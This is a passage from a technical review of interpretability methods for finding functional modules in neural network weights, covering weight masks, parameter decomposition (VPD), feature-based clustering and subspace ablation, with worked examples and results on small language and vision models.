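$$S_{r,q} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert f_r(x) - f_r^{(-q)}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $f_r(x)$ is the output for task $r$ on input $x$, and $f_r^{(-q)}(x)$ is the same output without weight $q$. For each task, they kept the highest-scoring quarter of each weight table, leaving out weights with practically no effect. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 units and computed $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ for short binary numbers.

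When training included no penalty on weight size, the selected weights were numerous and preserved their task only partly. With a penalty on absolute size, which drives unneeded weights towards zero, a much smaller set preserved the task almost fully. The more usual penalty on squared size did not have this effect. Specialisation grew mostly in the later layers, while the first layer kept serving several tasks. Shi and colleagues scored how far the weights' effects were concentrated on single tasks, and in the last hidden layer a strong penalty raised this score from 0.28 to 0.88.

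They then fed $a$ and $b$ to the selected addition weights, rounded the output to binary digits, and passed it with $a$ to the selected multiplication weights. Without retraining, this combination computed $a(a+b)$ about as well as the full network when the penalty was strong. The result fits the suspicion that routing is the obstacle to reuse, because the researchers did the routing themselves. It does not show that the network reuses its addition weights when it computes $a(a+b)$ on its own.

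This gives an auditor only limited evidence. Shi and colleagues count correct binary digits, and always giving the more common value for each digit would get at least half of them right. A set of weights can therefore score fairly well on a task it cannot do. Keeping the selected weights also tests only whether they are sufficient for the task, not whether they are necessary.

A weight that helps perform the task may also score close to zero when another route gives the same answer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss redundant routes, which is a serious weakness if networks often learn the same function twice.

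### Good behaviour with the same weights

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, made separation a formal requirement. They split a classifier into one component per class, each with its own mask over the frozen model, and combined the components' scores into a prediction. Their masks keep or drop whole units rather than single weights. A model passes if it meets three conditions:

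- The combined components disagree with the original model on at most 10% of difficult inputs, meaning the 20% for which the model's top two scores are closest.
- No two components overlap by more than 0.5, where overlap is the number of units that both keep divided by the number that at least one keeps.
- Each component drops at least 30% of the units.

BERT-small passed on DBPedia-14, a dataset of texts in 14 categories. The components disagreed with the model on 5.2% of difficult inputs, or 6.4% with an allowance for sampling error, and the highest overlap between components was 0.36. The same type of model failed on a news dataset with four categories, where disagreement was 21%. Two image classifiers also failed, because preserving their behaviour required components that shared most of their parts.

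The comparison with ordinary pruning is probably more useful to an auditor. On DBPedia-14, a standard method that removes individual weights produced the best decomposition judged by behaviour alone, with components that disagreed with the original on only 1% of difficult inputs. But the components overlapped by 0.99, so each class had received practically the same subnetwork.

The overlap limit is fairly generous, however. Each component in the successful case kept half of the units. Two random halves would share a quarter of all units and cover three-quarters between them, which gives an overlap of 0.33. A highest overlap of 0.36 rules out identical components, but it is not evidence that each class has its own part of the network. The conditions also don't require removing a component and checking that the network still recognizes the other classes.

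The result also depended on the masks' starting values. When Lee and colleagues based these on the size of the weights instead of making them uniform, overlap rose from 0.36 to 0.92 and disagreement from 5.2% to 12.7%. The model and the task were the same, so an auditor could have reported separate or almost identical components depending on this setting. An audit that relies on masks should therefore repeat the search with several sets of starting values.

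Even a stable mask must keep or drop each weight as a whole. If a weight contributes to both addition and subtraction, an auditor can list it under both, but a developer can't delete only its contribution to subtraction without first splitting its value between the two tasks.

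## Can weights be separated when every mechanism is spread across them?

Parameter decomposition splits the value of each weight instead of sorting whole weights into groups. It expresses the network's weights as a sum of parameter components, so a weight of 0.7 might be 0.5 from one component plus 0.2 from another. If the network used the first component only to subtract numbers, a developer could permanently remove that component and leave this weight at 0.2.

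Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). Their example is a network that has learned that the sky is blue. Many units in several layers may help store this fact, but they contend that a single direction in the space of all the weights implements it. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs that call for the fact, while removing the direction should make no difference on any other input.

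### One matrix, two splits

The difficulty is that any set of weights can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Take a layer that receives two numbers and passes them on unchanged. Its weights form the 2×2 identity matrix, and here are two ways to split it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

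In the first split, which follows the axes, one part copies the first number and the other copies the second. In the second split, which follows the diagonals, one part outputs the average of the two numbers in both places. The other outputs half their difference, with a plus sign in the first place and a minus sign in the second. Both splits give the right answer on every input, but they divide the work differently:

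| Input | Split along the axes | Split along the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) + (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) + (1.5, −1.5) |
| (3, 3) | (3, 0) + (0, 3) | (3, 3) + (0, 0) |

If the layer only receives inputs with one nonzero number, one part of the first split is enough for each input, while both parts of the second split are always needed. If the two numbers are always equal or opposite, the reverse is true. If the numbers vary independently, both parts of either split are nearly always needed, so there is little reason to say that the layer has two modules.

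The weights are identical in all three cases. An auditor who clustered them would always get the split along the axes, with the maximum Q of 0.5. A mask over the weights could not find the split along the diagonals either, because the parts of that split have nonzero values where the matrix has zeros. Parameter decomposition therefore has to run the model on data. It returns weight vectors, but chooses among the possible ways to write the weights as a sum by testing the model's behaviour.

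### From attributions to random ablations

Braun and colleagues tried to split a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Their attribution-based method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the $k$ highest-scoring components and trains those components to reproduce the original output. In three toy models whose mechanisms were known in advance, the method recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

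*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why the earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, would not have worked on much larger networks. Every component is as large as the whole network, so 1,000 components need 1,000 times the memory. The researcher also has to guess $k$, the number of components active on each input, beforehand, and the method fails if the guess is far off. Finally, the method uses gradients to estimate what would happen if a component were removed, and these estimates are often poor.

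Their replacement uses only rank-one subcomponents. A rank-one matrix consists of a read vector $v$ and a write vector $u$, and it turns an input $x$ into $u\,(v\cdot x)$. All four parts in the identity example have this form. For instance, the matrix with 0.5 everywhere reads the sum of the two numbers and writes half of it to each place. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, storing a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824.

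The method also replaces gradients with ablations. Small helper networks predict a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If $g$ is 0, it may end up on, off or anywhere in between, and the output should stay the same regardless. A penalty on $g$ stops the helper networks from calling everything important. This worked on the earlier toy models and on two harder ones that had defeated the attribution-based method, but the paper did not try it on a language model.

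### Why an adversary chooses the ablations

In April 2026, a team from the interpretability company Goodfire and the research programme MATS applied the approach to a small language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call their version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It has four requirements:

- Parameter-faithful: the components add up to the original weights. A remainder term holds whatever the subcomponents miss, and training pushes it towards zero.
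- Minimal: on any input, as few components as possible are causally important.
- Mechanistically faithful: every set of components that includes the important ones reproduces the model's output.
- Simple: each component contains as little machinery as possible.

A rank-one subcomponent can still be too complex, because it can serve two unrelated purposes on different inputs. VPD therefore adds a penalty of roughly $n\log_2(1+n)$ for a subcomponent that is important at $n$ positions in the text. The penalty is about 4,600 for one subcomponent important at 512 positions, but about 4,100 in total for two important at 256 positions each, so training favours splitting the first into two.

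The third requirement is stricter than the usual test of sufficiency, in which the auditor ablates everything else at once. Suppose subcomponent A raises the score of some word by 5 and subcomponent B lowers it by 5. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, so an auditor using the usual test would count both as unimportant, even though ablating either one alone shifts the score by 5. A fake decomposition could also pass the usual test. One could invent a separate component for every training example that gives the right output on that example and is declared unimportant on all others. This is a lookup table and would reveal nothing about the network. It fails the stricter test because the invented components interfere with each other when several are on.

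Nobody can check every combination of ablations, and random samples may miss the worst ones. With 100 pairs like A and B, random values of $m$ would typically shift the score by about 20, because most of the effects cancel. Keeping all the parts that raise the score and ablating all the parts that lower it would shift it by 500. VPD therefore also trains against an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the permitted ablations step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they left the adversary out of training, it could later make the decomposition's predictions worse than random.

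A completely unrestricted adversary would make the test too strict, though. In theory, a network can hold more mechanisms than it has units, and each unused mechanism adds a little noise that mostly cancels out. An adversary could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction, making a reasonable decomposition fail. For evaluation, the researchers make the adversary use the same ablations on all the texts in a batch, so it tends to find flaws that affect many inputs. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which ablations people would realistically want to perform.

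### Results on a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP weight matrices but left out the matrices that convert words to numbers and back. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents. On average, 205 of them, or about 2% of those in use, were important at any one position in a text.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model still predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. They also give each result as the share of the original training compute after which the model had been equally good:

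| Subcomponents in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones on, others partly ablated at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents together come close to the original model. But an explanation based only on the 2% that count as important on each input describes a noticeably weaker model than the one a developer would release.

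Robustness to adversarially chosen ablations is also limited. The divergence from the original predictions, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations and 25 after 160 steps. Ablating some combinations of subcomponents that count as unimportant can therefore still change the output drastically.

The main alternative to VPD is the transcoder, a separate, wider network trained to imitate an MLP layer with few units active at a time. When each method was trained in its standard way, VPD gave better predictions for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers also trained the transcoders to match the model's final output. Replacing all four MLP layers with some of these transcoders increased the loss by only 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

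But these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. The best of them had always received the original model's signals as input. Transcoders of the same kind increased the loss by about 3 when their input had already passed through other transcoders. VPD's results hardly changed between these conditions, presumably because its parts belong to the original network. For an audit, that stability seems more important than a slightly better score, since a transcoder can approximate a layer's output while computing it differently.

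VPD also seems less likely to produce extra parts when given more capacity. With eight times the capacity, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, while the number of transcoder units in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

### Attention that crosses heads

Researchers usually analyse an attention layer one head at a time. In each head, a table of query weights and a table of key weights determine how much one position in the text draws on another. Once VPD has split both tables, the score in head $h$ between a later position with activations $x$ and an earlier one with activations $y$ becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

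$$\text{score}_h = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c\cdot x)\,\big(u_{c,h}^\top R_\tau\, u_{c',h}\big)\,(v_{c'}\cdot y)$$

Here $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents, and $R_\tau$ depends on the distance between the two positions. All heads share the same read vectors, so one pair can act in several heads at once.

In the second layer, one such pair was important almost everywhere, and its effect was strongest at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query half, attention to recent text fell sharply in every head that had paid much attention to it. Ablating other query subcomponents had no comparable effect. One head in that layer specialises in the previous word by the usual measure, but an auditor who removed it as "the previous-word module" would have left much of the mechanism in the other heads. This may be one reason the circuits of whole heads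 and MLPs that Li and Subramani tested were so unselective.

Some mechanisms are less widely distributed. A pair that responds to phrases such as "it is" operates mainly in one head and weakly in a second. It often connects "is" to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Small circuits that leave too much out

The researchers also looked for the subcomponents behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts "her" with everything else turned off, and found six. With only these active, the probability rose to 0.895. Four carry information from "princess" that points to a female pronoun, and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun.

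When an adversary controlled all but the six subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search for a set that could withstand the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and with these "her" still had a probability of 0.443 under attack. The six are sufficient by the ordinary definition, but only because it turns off the subcomponents that favour other words.

The problem also appears in an ordinary ablation, so it isn't limited to the worst possible combination of missing parts, which might never arise in practice. In a second example, the model predicts a closing bracket after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention outputs of the second layer from the full model cut the probability to 0.015. In the isolated circuit, with everything else off, removing the same outputs left it at almost 1. An auditor who studied only the circuit would conclude that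 the model doesn't need a step it relies on heavily. Bushnaq and colleagues believe this problem affects much of the published work on circuits, and they make a similar criticism of learned weight masks.

### Editing a mechanism by hand

Because subcomponents are made of weights, a developer can change one directly. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this to make a model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" always following a colon that starts an emoticon. Colons have many other uses, so a rule that applied to every colon would not work.

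They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one of these and replaced its write vector:

$$W' = W - u v^\top + u' v^\top$$

The read vector $v$ stays the same, so the subcomponent responds to the same inputs as before. The new write vector $u'$ makes it raise the score of "o".

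The hand edit raised the probability of "o" as intended. To measure side effects, the researchers compared the edited model's predictions with the original's, both on the 20 tokens on either side of each target and on text from the whole dataset where the subcomponent was not important. They also compared the edit with low-rank adapters, which are small updates to the same weight table learned from examples. For the same increase in the probability of "o", adapters trained on ten examples caused smaller side effects than the hand edit near the targets but larger ones across the dataset. Adapters trained on 947 examples caused smaller side effects than the hand edit on both measures.

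Ordinary training therefore worked better when it had enough examples. But the researchers had used the subcomponent to find those examples, so the adapters also benefited from the decomposition. They describe the emoticon task as cherry-picked, because the model happened to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. They also measured success only where the edited subcomponent was active. Five other subcomponents respond to emoticons too, so we can't tell from the result what share of all emoticons changed.

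A further experiment on the same model, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, trained selected subcomponents. Results improved as soon as the author switched to a single subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. The author describes the work as an exploratory hackathon project. It is weak evidence, but it also suggests that some subcomponents can be changed for a specific purpose. Neither experiment tried to remove a capability. Bushnaq and colleagues mention erasing knowledge of biology as a possible use but did not attempt it.

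### From subcomponents to components

A subcomponent belongs to a single weight table, while a mechanism such as subtraction would probably involve several. VPD therefore includes a method for grouping subcomponents into larger components. It starts with each subcomponent on its own and repeatedly merges pairs, choosing mostly those that reduce the following cost:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_i s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i)$$

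Here $k$ is the number of components, $s_i$ is the number of positions where component $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is its number of subcomponents. The first term measures the work of naming the components in use, and the second measures the work of examining what is inside them. Merging two subcomponents leaves one fewer name to list whenever both are important, but adds unnecessary material to examine whenever only one is.

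The setting $\alpha$ controls how often two subcomponents must occur together before they count as one component. If there are 10,000 components and two subcomponents are important equally often, a value of 1 favours merging them when each is important at more than about 13% of the positions where the other is. A value of 10 raises this threshold to about 60%. An auditor could therefore report one subtraction module or several for the same model, depending on $\alpha$. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, and rarely used the groups, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

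The method also counts subcomponents together only when they are important at the same position in the text. In "226 − 68 =", one subcomponent might be important at the minus sign and another at the equals sign. Even if they always worked together, the method would not group them on that basis.

### How far the method reaches

A model with 67 million parameters is small by current standards. Llama3-8B, in which Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic, is about 120 times larger. In a May post carried by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for use at scale on models that people care about. In the paper, they are more cautious and expect that larger models will require further improvements. The computation required may be one obstacle. The network that predicts causal importance has eight layers and a width of 2,048, which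 implies roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model being analysed.

VPD also traces which subcomponents influence which others on a given input, but it does not yet explain how they combine in the non-linear steps between weight matrices. For subtraction, an auditor might therefore know which subcomponents carry the two numbers and which raise the score of the answer, but not how the model computes the answer from the numbers.

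Repeated runs also produce different parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model again with different random starting values, the best-matching subcomponents had an average similarity of 0.28, where 1 means identical and untrained subcomponents score 0.01. Comparing only the read vectors or only the write vectors gave about 0.5, while one kind of transcoder reached 0.81.

The researchers doubt that this necessarily counts against the method. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, and note that calling any of them the "ground truth" requires accepting that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. In the identity example, the inputs sometimes favour one split and sometimes none. If language models are partly like the case where no split is favoured, two careful audits could attribute subtraction to different subcomponents, and both decompositions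 could meet VPD's four requirements equally well.

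## Is a module whatever reads or writes the same feature?

Parameter decomposition uses a model's behaviour to choose among ways of splitting its weights. The feature-based definition relies entirely on behaviour, and it can give different modules depending on whether an auditor groups units by the features they read or the features they write.

### Four units, grouped in two ways

Suppose a small network answers subtraction problems, and four of its units behave as follows:

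| Unit | Active when the problem starts with | Raises the score of |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 3 |
| D | 12 | 3 |

On "9 − 4", units A and C are both active, and other units that read the second number determine whether the answer is 5 or 3. Grouping units by shared input pairs A with C and B with D, while grouping them by shared output pairs A with B and C with D, so the two groupings have no pair in common.

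Suppose also that 5% of problems start with 9, another 5% start with 12, and each unit is either on or off. The activities of A and C then have a correlation of 1, while those of A and B have a correlation of about −0.05. An auditor who looked only at activity would not group A and B together, although they have the same effect on the output.

The choice matters if a developer wants to delete a module. Deleting A and C weakens the network on problems that start with 9, whatever the answer is. Deleting A and B weakens it on problems with the answer 5, whichever of the two numbers they start with.

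### How far the two groupings agree

Lange and colleagues tested in 2022 whether the two groupings differ in trained networks too. They treated a module as a cluster of units in one layer that function alike, and used four measures of how alike two units $i$ and $j$ are:

| Measure | Formula | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | $\lvert\mathrm{cov}(h_i,h_j)\rvert$ | upstream |
| Input sensitivity | $\left\lvert\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x}\right\rvert$ | upstream |
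| Output sensitivity | $\left\lvert\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\right\rvert$ | downstream |
| Loss Hessian | $\left\lvert\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right\rvert$ | downstream |

Here $h_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $x$ is the input image, $y$ is the list of output scores, $L$ is the prediction error and $K$ is the number of images. Covariance is high if the activities of two units rise and fall together from image to image. Input sensitivity is high if the same pixels affect both units, and output sensitivity is high if both units affect the same output scores. The loss Hessian is high if changing one unit alters how much the other affects the error.

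Each measure also has a version that corrects for how variable the units are, which makes eight in total. For each, the researchers searched for the grouping with the highest Q, using similarity in place of connection strength. The search also determined the number of clusters, which was rarely more than six in a layer of 64 units.

In the main experiment, Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks with two hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits, and kept the 249 that got at least 80% right. Upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which units belonged together, and so did downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. The same division appeared in networks with wider layers and in networks with five hidden layers. The researchers show agreement only as colours on a map, so the gap is hard to quantify.

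Low agreement could be misleading if a layer has many different groupings that are almost equally good. To check this, they took the clusters from one measure and calculated their Q using another measure's similarities. The results broadly confirmed the division.

Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so stable downstream clusters aren't by themselves evidence of learned functions. Of the training methods, dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, raised Q the most. The researchers had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many units, but it seems to have turned groups of units into near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could stand in for another. A high Q may therefore reflect redundancy within a layer more than a division of labour.

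The networks were small, and digit recognition may not have a modular solution. Lange and colleagues think the two kinds of grouping could match more closely in larger models trained on more structured tasks.

### Reading and writing in language models

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) compared input and output for single features in two Gemma-2 models. The features came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens whose scores its direction would raise most if the model converted it directly into token scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes the listed tokens.

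Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8, for example, responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than write about primary things.

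The scores exaggerate the split somewhat, because a feature can score high on both only if it promotes the same words that activate it. A feature that was active on "San" and promoted "Francisco" would have an input score of zero, despite its clear trigger. The practical result is more convincing. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, amplifying a feature produced 1.1 to 1.4 of its listed tokens per text on average, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 without this selection.

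This is a reason to be cautious about modules named after the texts that activate them. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) groups units in Qwen2.5-3B and names each group by having a language model summarise the texts that activate it most. The names also depend on how many groups the researcher asks for. With ten groups, one is for writing, and with twenty there are separate groups for creative, formal and professional writing. Such a name describes what the units respond to, but doesn't establish that the model needs them to write.

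Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, require units to match on both sides. For each unit in a circuit of Llama 3.1 8B, they estimate how much each input token contributes to its activity and how much the unit contributes to each candidate output. Two units' similarity is then the harmonic mean of their input similarity $a$ and output similarity $b$, with negative values counted as zero:

$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

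If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. The researchers chose the harmonic mean partly because they often saw units with similar inputs push the output in opposite directions. Two such units would score as alike on Lange and colleagues' output-sensitivity measure, because it ignores the sign.

For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues sorted the units into 16 groups. Only 0.1% of pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14 to 20% for standard clustering methods. But the groups were not very distinct. Their silhouette score was 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that units are much closer to their own group than to others. A strict requirement can also force every unit into its own module, as it would in the subtraction example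 above, where every pair of units has a similarity of zero.

### Correlated activity is not shared computation

A network might count the ducks in a picture and, separately, the shadows. Many of the shadows belong to ducks, so pictures with more ducks usually have more shadows. Even if the network uses separate units for the two counts, the activities of the two sets of units will be strongly correlated. If each duck casts one shadow, and the number of other shadows varies independently with a quarter of the variance of the duck count, the correlation between the two counts is about 0.89. An auditor who grouped units by covariance would probably report a single module for both.

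Mutual information has the same problem. It measures how many bits knowing one unit's activity tells us about another's:

$$I(B;C)=\sum_{b,c}P(b,c)\log_2\frac{P(b,c)}{P(b)\,P(c)}$$

Mutual information can detect relationships that correlation misses, but it still only measures how much information two units share. They may share it because one sends it to the other, or because both get it from the input image.

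Subtracting whatever both units share with the input doesn't solve this. Suppose a network receives the number 12, unit B divides it by 3, and unit C adds B's result to the original number. C uses the 4 from B to reach 16. But anyone who knows the input can work out both 4 and 16, so the input contains everything B and C share. The subtraction leaves zero, as it would for the ducks and shadows.

One proposed solution is to intervene. The researcher sets B to values it normally takes, but chooses them without regard to the current input, and records how C responds. The measure then replaces the observed relationship between B and C with the effect of the intervention:

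$$I(B\to C)=\sum_{b,c}P(b)\,P\big(c\mid \mathrm{do}(B=b)\big)\log_2\frac{P\big(c\mid \mathrm{do}(B=b)\big)}{P(c)}$$

The term $\mathrm{do}(B=b)$ means that we set B to $b$ by hand. If we set the duck count to 7 in a picture of two ducks, the shadow count doesn't change, and the measure is zero. If we set B to 9 in the arithmetic network, C outputs 21 instead of 16, so the measure detects that C uses B's result.

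When this measure was proposed, it had been tried only on a simple coin-toss thought experiment, not on realistic networks. There was no proof that it was the right measure, and it was unclear how to apply it to modules that span several layers and exchange information in both directions. It also applies to only one pair of parts at a time. Finding modules with it would mean comparing many ways of dividing the network, which would take too much computation in a large model without shortcuts.

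Studies of language models more often try to rule out particular common causes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the units engaged by 46 tasks from four cognitive domains and finds that tasks from the same domain share more of them. Prompts from one domain might resemble each other, so the study controls for four measures of how similar the prompts are in meaning. The effect of domain remains, which makes similarity in meaning an unlikely explanation, but the tasks could have other things in common.

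### From units to subspaces

All of these groupings apart from those of Arad and colleagues are made of whole units. Saha and colleagues allow modules to cut across units, and distinguish three degrees of freedom in how they may do so. Suppose a layer has two units, task A depends on a signal $a$, and task B depends on a signal $b$:

| Activities of the two units | What separates the signals |
|---|---|
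| $(a,\ b)$ | sorting the units (a permutation) |
| $(a-b,\ a+b)$ | a rotation |
| $(a+b,\ b)$ | a general linear map |

In the middle row, both units carry both signals, but the signals lie along perpendicular directions, so rotating the space by 45° lines them up with the axes. In the last row, the directions are only 45° apart. A rotation preserves angles, so it can't separate the signals, but subtracting the second activity from the first gives $(a,\ b)$.

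For a real layer with activations $h$, the method learns a map $Q$ and divides $Qh$ into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder. During training, one linear readout has to produce task A's answers from the first block, and another has to produce task B's answers from the second. Training therefore rewards blocks that contain enough information for their own task. To test whether the network depends on a block, the researchers set it to zero at every time step while running the network on new trials.

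They summarise the result in a double-dissociation index:

$$\mathrm{DDI}=\max\big(\min(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{sel}},\Delta_2^{\mathrm{sel}})-\max(\Delta_1^{\mathrm{col}},\Delta_2^{\mathrm{col}}),\ 0\big)$$

Each $\Delta^{\mathrm{sel}}$ is the loss of accuracy on the task that an ablation was meant to harm, and each $\Delta^{\mathrm{col}}$ is the loss on the other task. The index compares the smaller of the two intended losses with the larger of the two unintended ones.

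Saha and colleagues applied this to networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Intact networks got 87.2% right on both tasks. Without the motion subspace, they got 50.8% right on motion and 83.6% on colour. Without the colour subspace, they got 84.6% right on motion and 55.8% on colour. The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Each judgement had only two possible answers, so guessing would get half of them right, and even a perfect dissociation would give an index of only about 0.37.

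In the main experiment, each network had 256 units and learned 11 tasks. The comparison used two tasks that share no computation: pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the softplus activation function, whose output is always positive, and others used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1.

| What the researchers ablated | Softplus | Tanh |
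|---|---|---|
| Units, assigned by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Units, with a learned assignment | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus and tanh networks learned the same two tasks to more than 95% accuracy, but 74% of units in the softplus networks varied mainly in one task, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Clustering single units was not enough to find independent subspaces in the tanh networks, although Lange and colleagues had argued that it often is.

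### Could a flexible map create the separation?

A general linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, and with enough freedom it might produce a split that reflects the map more than the network. Weight masks raise the same concern, because they can make even a random network perform a task.

Ablation on new trials answers part of this objection. A new readout might extract the right answer from signals that the network never uses. In an ablation test, the network answers with its own weights, so it can fail only if it depended on something the researchers removed or disturbed. Using new trials also rules out a split that works only for the training examples.

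But the reported values for the linear map, 0.70 and 0.47, are probably somewhat optimistic. They are the highest among all the subspace sizes and limits on stretching that the researchers tried. During training, the researchers also saved whichever version did best on an approximation of the index.

The controls suggest that this selection did not create the effect. For pairs of tasks that share their core computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, the highest index for any linear map was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. In ten motion-and-colour networks, the learned maps averaged 0.26. Random maps with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01, so a map's flexibility alone does not explain the learned maps' higher index.

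The subspaces did not contain everything the tasks needed, though. When Saha and colleagues ablated the remainder in the motion-and-colour networks, accuracy on both tasks fell from about 87% to 72%, so the remainder evidently holds something both tasks use. An auditor could report that the motion subspace is necessary and fairly selective, but not that it contains everything the motion task needs.

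### Retrieval and ablation

The results for vision and language models come from retrieval tests instead. For each image, the researchers looked up its 99 nearest neighbours in a "content" subspace and in a "style" subspace. With the general linear map, the style subspace of the image model Swin-Base returned 16.1 times as many images in the same style as the content subspace did. The content subspace returned 5.3 times as many images with the same content as the style subspace did. Sorting whole units gave ratios of only 1.1 and 1.0. In the language model Pythia-410M, the nearest neighbour in the grammar subspace had the right grammar about 16 times as often as the nearest neighbour in the meaning subspace did. The nearest neighbour in the meaning subspace had the right meaning about three times as often as the one in the grammar subspace did.

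With random labels, the ratios for the image model returned to about 1, so these subspaces reflect something in its activations. According to the paper's abstract, the separations in both kinds of model appear under ablation, but the discussion lists ablation tests as a next step.

Information can be easy to read from a direction that hardly affects the network's accuracy. In the motion-and-colour networks, an older method found the single direction along which activity best predicted the motion of the stimulus. That direction explained 77% of the variation, yet removing it lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

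Some ablation evidence supports a related split in language models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits for formal tasks, which test grammar, with circuits for functional tasks, which put language to use. Each circuit preserved performance on other tasks of its own kind better than on tasks of the other kind. But these circuits consisted of units and larger parts, so the result doesn't confirm the subspaces that Saha and colleagues found.

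### Blocking a signal and changing the weights

Even a successful ablation of a subspace leaves the network itself unchanged. At every step, extra code replaces the activations $h$ with

$$\Pi h, \qquad \Pi = Q^{-1}MQ$$

where $M$ sets the unwanted block to zero and keeps the others. Anyone who has the weights can run the network without this code and get the full capability back immediately.

A developer could make the block permanent by editing the weights that read the signal. If a table of weights $W$ reads $h$, the developer can replace it with $W\Pi$, because $W(\Pi h)=(W\Pi)h$. In the recurrent networks above, doing this to every table that reads the activations would give exactly the same outputs as the run-time block. But the network would still compute the signal and keep it in its activations, and further training could change the edited weights so that they read it again.

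Stopping the signal at its source requires different edits. In a transformer's MLP, replacing $W_2$ and $b_2$ with $\Pi W_2$ and $\Pi b_2$ would prevent that layer from writing into the subspace. But the units that detect the relevant inputs would remain, and other layers might write the same signal. In the recurrent networks, the outputs of the activation function go straight into $h$, so there is no output matrix like $W_2$ to edit. The developer would have to change the weights that feed the units, and most of the units in the tanh networks are used in both tasks.

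## What does a population of heuristics look like inside a model?

The units that Llama3-8B uses to subtract share a role, but grouping units by their inputs or outputs would scatter them. Some respond to the first number, some to the second and some to the result, and they raise the scores of many different answers. Nikankin and colleagues' running example from October 2024, the prompt "226 − 68 =", shows how the units fill this role.

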